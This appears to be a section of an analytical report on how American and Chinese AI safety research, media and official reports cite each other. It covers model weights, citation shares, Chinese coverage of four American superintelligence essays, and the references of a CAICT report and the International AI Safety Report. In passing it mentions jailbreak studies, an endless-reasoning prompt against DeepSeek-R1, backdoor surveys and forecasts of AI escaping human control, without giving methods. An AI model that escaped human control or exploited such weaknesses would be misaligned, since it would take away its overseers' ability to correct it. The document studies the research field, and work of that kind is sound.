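The spread of Qwen and DeepSeek makes the two countries' safety research more mutually dependent in one practical sense. Researchers need a model's weights to look inside it or retrain it, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep the weights of their strongest models private. Chinese companies publish the weights of capable models. The papers in Dunivin's sample that use several families of models are mostly computer science, and among the ones from 2026, Qwen appears in 62.1%, GPT in 64.6% and Llama in 41.3%. If Alibaba stopped publishing Qwen's weights, many laboratories abroad would have to find other models to study, though they could keep the ones they had already downloaded.

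Including a model in a comparison is weak evidence of reliance on the people who made it. Dunivin reads such comparisons as showing which models researchers think they have to test. One rough way to judge reliance is to ask what would be left of a paper without the foreign work. A team that tests a new jailbreak defence on Qwen could switch to Llama and have the same paper with different numbers. A team that drops a benchmark others in the field use can no longer compare its results with theirs, which is a real but limited loss. If the defence itself extends a method from Peking University, the paper could not have been written without the Chinese work.

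A paper can use the other country's model to show that the model is unsafe, without building on that country's safety research. Examples are American papers that find DeepSeek easy to jailbreak and Chinese papers that attack Llama.

Testing the other country's models also affects the citation measures, because papers usually cite the report that describes the model they tested. In the invented example from the start, American papers give 4% of their references to Chinese work, an average of 1.6 references in a paper with 40. If each American paper also tested Qwen and added one reference to Alibaba's report, the average would rise to 2.6 out of 41, or about 6.3%.

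| Invented case | References | To Chinese work | Share | Intensity | Asymmetry index A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 40 | 1.6 | 4% | 0.4 | 0.47 |
| With one reference to Qwen | 41 | 2.6 | 6.3% | 0.63 | 0.27 |

The index falls from 0.47 to 0.27, so citation between the two countries looks much more mutual, even though American papers cite no more Chinese safety papers than before. In this example, the references in Chinese papers stay the same. If those papers also added references to American models, the index would fall less. A table of citation flows for safety research should probably put references to model reports in a separate column.

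The choice of model still matters, because a result from Qwen may not hold for other models. If researchers everywhere work mostly on Qwen, much of what the field believes about language models will reflect Alibaba's training choices. The chat versions of these models have also had safety training from their developers, so anyone who fine-tunes one starts from those developers' decisions, usually without citing any research behind them.

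Researchers also use models as tools, and in that role the models are harder to treat as interchangeable. Dunivin, who works in Stuttgart, used an OpenAI system to compile the list of model names and a DeepSeek model to label the passages that trained the classifiers. Errors in DeepSeek's labels would pass into the results. A safety team that has a Chinese model judge which answers are harmful takes the same kind of risk on a more contested question. It also adopts a Chinese company's idea of harm, just as Chinese teams that use GPT as a judge adopt an American company's.

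None of the published classifiers separates these cases. The usual "method" label covers tools, datasets and ideas together, and the FutureTech labels distinguish running a model from retraining it but not from studying it. A team could code a sample by hand, with separate labels for models studied, models used as tools, data and benchmarks, and safety methods. With 400 safety papers from each country, the margin of error on each share would be at most about five percentage points. That would be enough to detect a large difference in how often the countries adopt each other's methods, but estimating a share of 1% or 2%, which is quite possible for American use of Chinese methods, would require a bigger sample.

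## What safety reports and media in each country cite from abroad

Policymakers probably encounter foreign safety research more often in official reports and news summaries than in conference papers. Research cited in those reports and summaries can therefore affect policy even if no laboratory uses it. There is less evidence about these citations than about citations in papers, and it comes mainly from one study of Chinese media, an American scholar's notes on Chinese government reports, and the reference list of an international report.

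### Four American essays in Chinese media

*Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (AI Frontiers, 2026) examines Chinese media coverage of four essays that predict superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, within a few years. Its author, then a fellow with the Centre for the Governance of AI, collected 61 mainland Chinese sources that discuss one of the essays.

| Essay | Main argument | Chinese sources |
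|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness*, by Leopold Aschenbrenner | The United States should keep its lead through a Manhattan Project for AI | 13 |
| *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang | States may deter one another from building superintelligence | 6 |
| *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and others | A scenario in which the two countries race to superintelligence | About 21 |
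| *The Adolescence of Technology*, by Dario Amodei | Powerful AI carries several large risks, which societies can defend against | About 21 |

The sources include financial news sites, accounts on the messaging platform WeChat, and threads on Zhihu, a question-and-answer website. Most had between 1,000 and 100,000 views. The author estimates that each of the last two essays probably had over a million readers in total, and each of the others had hundreds of thousands.

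The article doesn't describe the search for sources or report whether a second person checked the coding. It defines only one label, "neutral", for sources that take no position on the essay's content. By that definition, 85% of the sources, or about 52, were neutral.

Chinese summaries generally kept the warnings that advanced AI may arrive soon and escape human control, but they often left out US–China competition, a central theme of all four essays. Only 43% of the sources mentioned it, mostly in passing. The share was 60% for *AI 2027* and 18% for Amodei's essay.

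Three versions of Amodei's essay kept his account of AI's dangers but mostly removed his view of who poses them. The essay describes the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) as a threat that could use AI to build a totalitarian state. Wall Street News, a Chinese financial news provider, published a nearly complete translation that omitted the paragraph singling out the party. A headhunting firm's translation changed "CCP" to "large state entities". A third version, a summary, kept the idea that someone might misuse AI to seize power but didn't connect it with China.

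AI Frontiers attributes the omissions mostly to individual writers and editors. The original essays are available in China, and some sources discuss the passages about China openly, so a direct state order is less likely. Self-censorship is plausible. Editors may also have thought their readers cared more about technology than geopolitics, which might explain why the essay on deterrence had only six sources.

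### Does the coverage show Western influence?

The author concludes that Western safety writers influence Chinese discussion more than they may realise. The study is good evidence that a sizeable Chinese audience has encountered these writers' ideas, but weaker evidence that the ideas changed anyone's mind.

The author chose only sources that discuss a Western essay, so the sample can't show how much of China's discussion of AI risk draws on Western writing. If Chinese outlets published 3,000 items on AI risk over the same period, the 61 sources would be about 2% of the discussion, but if they published only 300, the share would be about 20%. It would be better to collect everything that a fixed set of outlets published on AI risk in certain months and record whose work each item discussed.

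The sample also cannot show Chinese ideas reaching American readers. A researcher who started with four Chinese essays and collected the American articles about them would find only American articles that discuss Chinese ideas. Finding out which flow is larger would require a study with comparable samples from both countries, and none seems to exist.

In April 2026 the American senator Bernie Sanders hosted a panel on the existential risks of AI, with the Chinese academics Xue Lan and Yi Zeng among the speakers. The AI Frontiers article cites the panel as evidence that Chinese commentators took Sanders's concerns seriously. The panel is also an example of Chinese academics addressing an American audience, which a search for coverage of Western essays would miss.

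The 85% figure also doesn't fully support the article's description of the coverage as mostly "serious, sympathetic engagement", because the study defines a neutral source as one that neither agrees nor disagrees with the essay. Some of the neutral summaries do sound sympathetic, such as one from AI Era, a WeChat account with millions of followers, which called Amodei "gentle and elegant". But a faithful summary can also be routine news about a famous chief executive.

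The article relies on research by Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI regulation, to explain how ideas get from readers into policy. According to Sheehan, Chinese academics, journalists and company researchers absorb international debates and bring them into rulemaking. That could well be happening with these essays, but the article doesn't trace an idea from any of them into a regulation. It found little involvement by state bodies. The Paper, a state media outlet, covered two of the essays, and a state-backed think tank discussed a third.

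The study suggests that diplomats can now assume that Chinese participants in AI talks, at least those who follow technology, know the Western arguments. That is probably true of many of them, but the study measured what media published, so we can only guess who read it.

### German and American sources in a Chinese official report

Documents that officials helped write are better evidence of which foreign work reaches them. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under China's industry ministry, published a report on AI safety governance in 2025. Four people affiliated with CAICT, an industry alliance, the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security wrote it. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, translated the first half of the report and highlighted several of its references in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security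 Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*.

Ding mentions three foreign works to show how closely Chinese officials and scholars follow research abroad.

| Foreign work | Origin | Subject in the Chinese report |
|---|---|---|
| *JailbreakRadar*, a working paper | CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security, Germany | New security risks |
| A list of ten critical vulnerabilities in language models | Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), an international community of security specialists | Security risks |
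| The AI Index | Stanford University | Fast-growing capabilities and "unknown risks", such as failures of value alignment |

Of these sources, only the AI Index is clearly American. *JailbreakRadar* is German, and OWASP has members from many countries, although its foundation is registered in the United States. Counting every foreign reference as American would make the report look about three times as dependent on American work as these examples suggest. The four "Western" essays in the media study were all by people working in the United States.

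The Chinese authors cited an inventory of vulnerabilities, a study of attacks and a set of measurements. These works differ from those essays in that a security official can use all three without accepting any prediction about superintelligence. A report by the research institute of the Chinese technology company Tencent also highlighted the OWASP list.

Ding, the translator, chose the three references to illustrate Chinese awareness of foreign work, so they can't show what share of the report's sources is foreign. They probably make the report look more international than its full reference list would. The citations may also miss some foreign influence. For example, the report raises concerns about value alignment, a term familiar from English-language safety research and common enough to use without a reference.

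Other material in the report is domestic or comes from incidents rather than research. For the amount of poor AI-generated content online, its authors rely on the Chinese news platform Jinri Toutiao, which said it had blocked more than 930,000 such items. They also mention KawaiiGPT, a hacking tool that spread on the American code-sharing site GitHub, and a game in which DeepSeek beat ChatGPT after making illegal moves. (They describe it as Chinese chess, which Ding thinks is a mistake.)

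Evidence about how models behave seems to come mainly from China. In ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, Ding describes a CAICT safety report from November 2025. The findings he highlights are all Chinese:

- CAICT tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, and rated two as high risk and nine as medium risk.
- CAICT and the financial technology company Ant Group found sensitive content in 6% of the reasoning processes of DeepSeek's R1 model.
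- Peking University researchers found a short prompt that made R1 reason without stopping.

It makes sense that CAICT would use foreign lists to decide which risks to worry about and its own tests to see how Chinese models perform, since few foreign laboratories would be better placed to test them under Chinese rules. But the evidence for this pattern comes from Ding's highlights, which can mislead. He had earlier concluded that CAICT's safety benchmark was shrinking to little more than tests for false statements, and he corrected himself in this issue because he had missed its assessments of coding models.

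Foreign writers would have trouble using some of these results even in translation because, as Ding notes, CAICT keeps most of them anonymous. An American analyst can learn that two of the 15 models were high risk, but would need the models' names to compare the finding with tests done elsewhere.

### Chinese work in the International AI Safety Report

For the American side, the best available document is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which reviews research on general-purpose AI for policymakers. The British government published it, and its chair, Yoshua Bengio, works in Montreal, but at least ten of its 33 writers work at American institutions. It is therefore only an indirect guide to what American experts notice.

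The first 740 references cover the background chapter and the risks up to loss of control. In ten of them, a Chinese company presents its own model. This count includes a preprint and its journal version separately, and leaves out Manus, an AI agent whose makers moved from China to Singapore. The references are numbered in order of appearance, so the title of each one and the references next to it suggest why it is cited.

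| Reference | Company | Probable purpose |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | Zhipu | Example of a language model |
| Hunyuan-Large | Tencent | Example of a language model |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | Example of a language model |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | Example of a language model |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | Example of a language model |
| Qwen-Image | Alibaba | Example of an image generator |
| Doubao 1.5-pro | ByteDance | Example of an AI agent |
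| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | Training small models on the output of larger ones |
| DeepSeek-R1 (preprint) | DeepSeek | Training models to reason |
| DeepSeek-R1 (journal version) | DeepSeek | Limits on training data |

These ten make up a little over 1% of the 740 references. OpenAI is the named author of 18 and Anthropic of 16. DeepSeek is the named author of three, and a fourth DeepSeek paper, the journal version of R1, lists individual researchers instead.

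Ten of the 18 OpenAI references are safety plans, misuse reports, or system cards, which describe a model's tests and risks. The ten Chinese references mainly describe how a company built a model and how well it performs. Bengio and colleagues therefore seem to cite Chinese companies' documents mostly to show which models exist. They seem to use American companies' documents as evidence about risks as well. Some of the evidence on Chinese models comes from outside China, such as an evaluation of DeepSeek-V3 by the American testing organisation METR.

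Publication habits may explain much of this difference. A review can't cite system cards that companies don't publish, and results that don't name the models tested, like most of CAICT's, are of limited use. The report thanks 18 industry reviewers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, but no Chinese company. The references after the first 740 are mostly about safeguards, risk management and open-weight models, so Chinese companies may appear more often there.

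Chinese researchers contribute more directly to the discussion of risk through survey papers. Three clear examples come from the same part of the list:

- *AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey*, led from Peking University by the first author of *BeaverTails*, appears among papers on how models acquire unintended goals.
- A survey of hallucination, the tendency of language models to state falsehoods, comes from the Harbin Institute of Technology and Huawei, and appears at the start of the references on reliability.
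- *Backdoor Learning: A Survey*, by researchers at Tsinghua University and Tencent, appears among papers on poisoned training data.

The list certainly includes other Chinese-led papers, but it gives no affiliations, and guessing from surnames would count many researchers in California and Singapore as Chinese. An accurate total would require looking up each author's affiliation. Surveys are also ambiguous evidence. Citing one shows that the writers found a Chinese team's overview useful, but the findings it summarises may come from anywhere.

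Two further references have both Chinese and Western authors. *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress*, published in *Science* in 2024, lists Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and Xue Lan of Tsinghua among its authors. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists Zhang and Xue. Both references appear among works on loss of control, the subject that Chinese summaries of the four American essays tended to keep.

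Bengio is the first author of both, so the report he chairs is partly citing his own work. Yao and Zhang are among its senior advisers. K. Y. Ng, who co-wrote the alignment survey, appears to be Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, who helped write the report. These references show that Chinese and Western safety experts work together at a senior level but, like joint papers, don't show how much Chinese research Western writers would cite without that contact.
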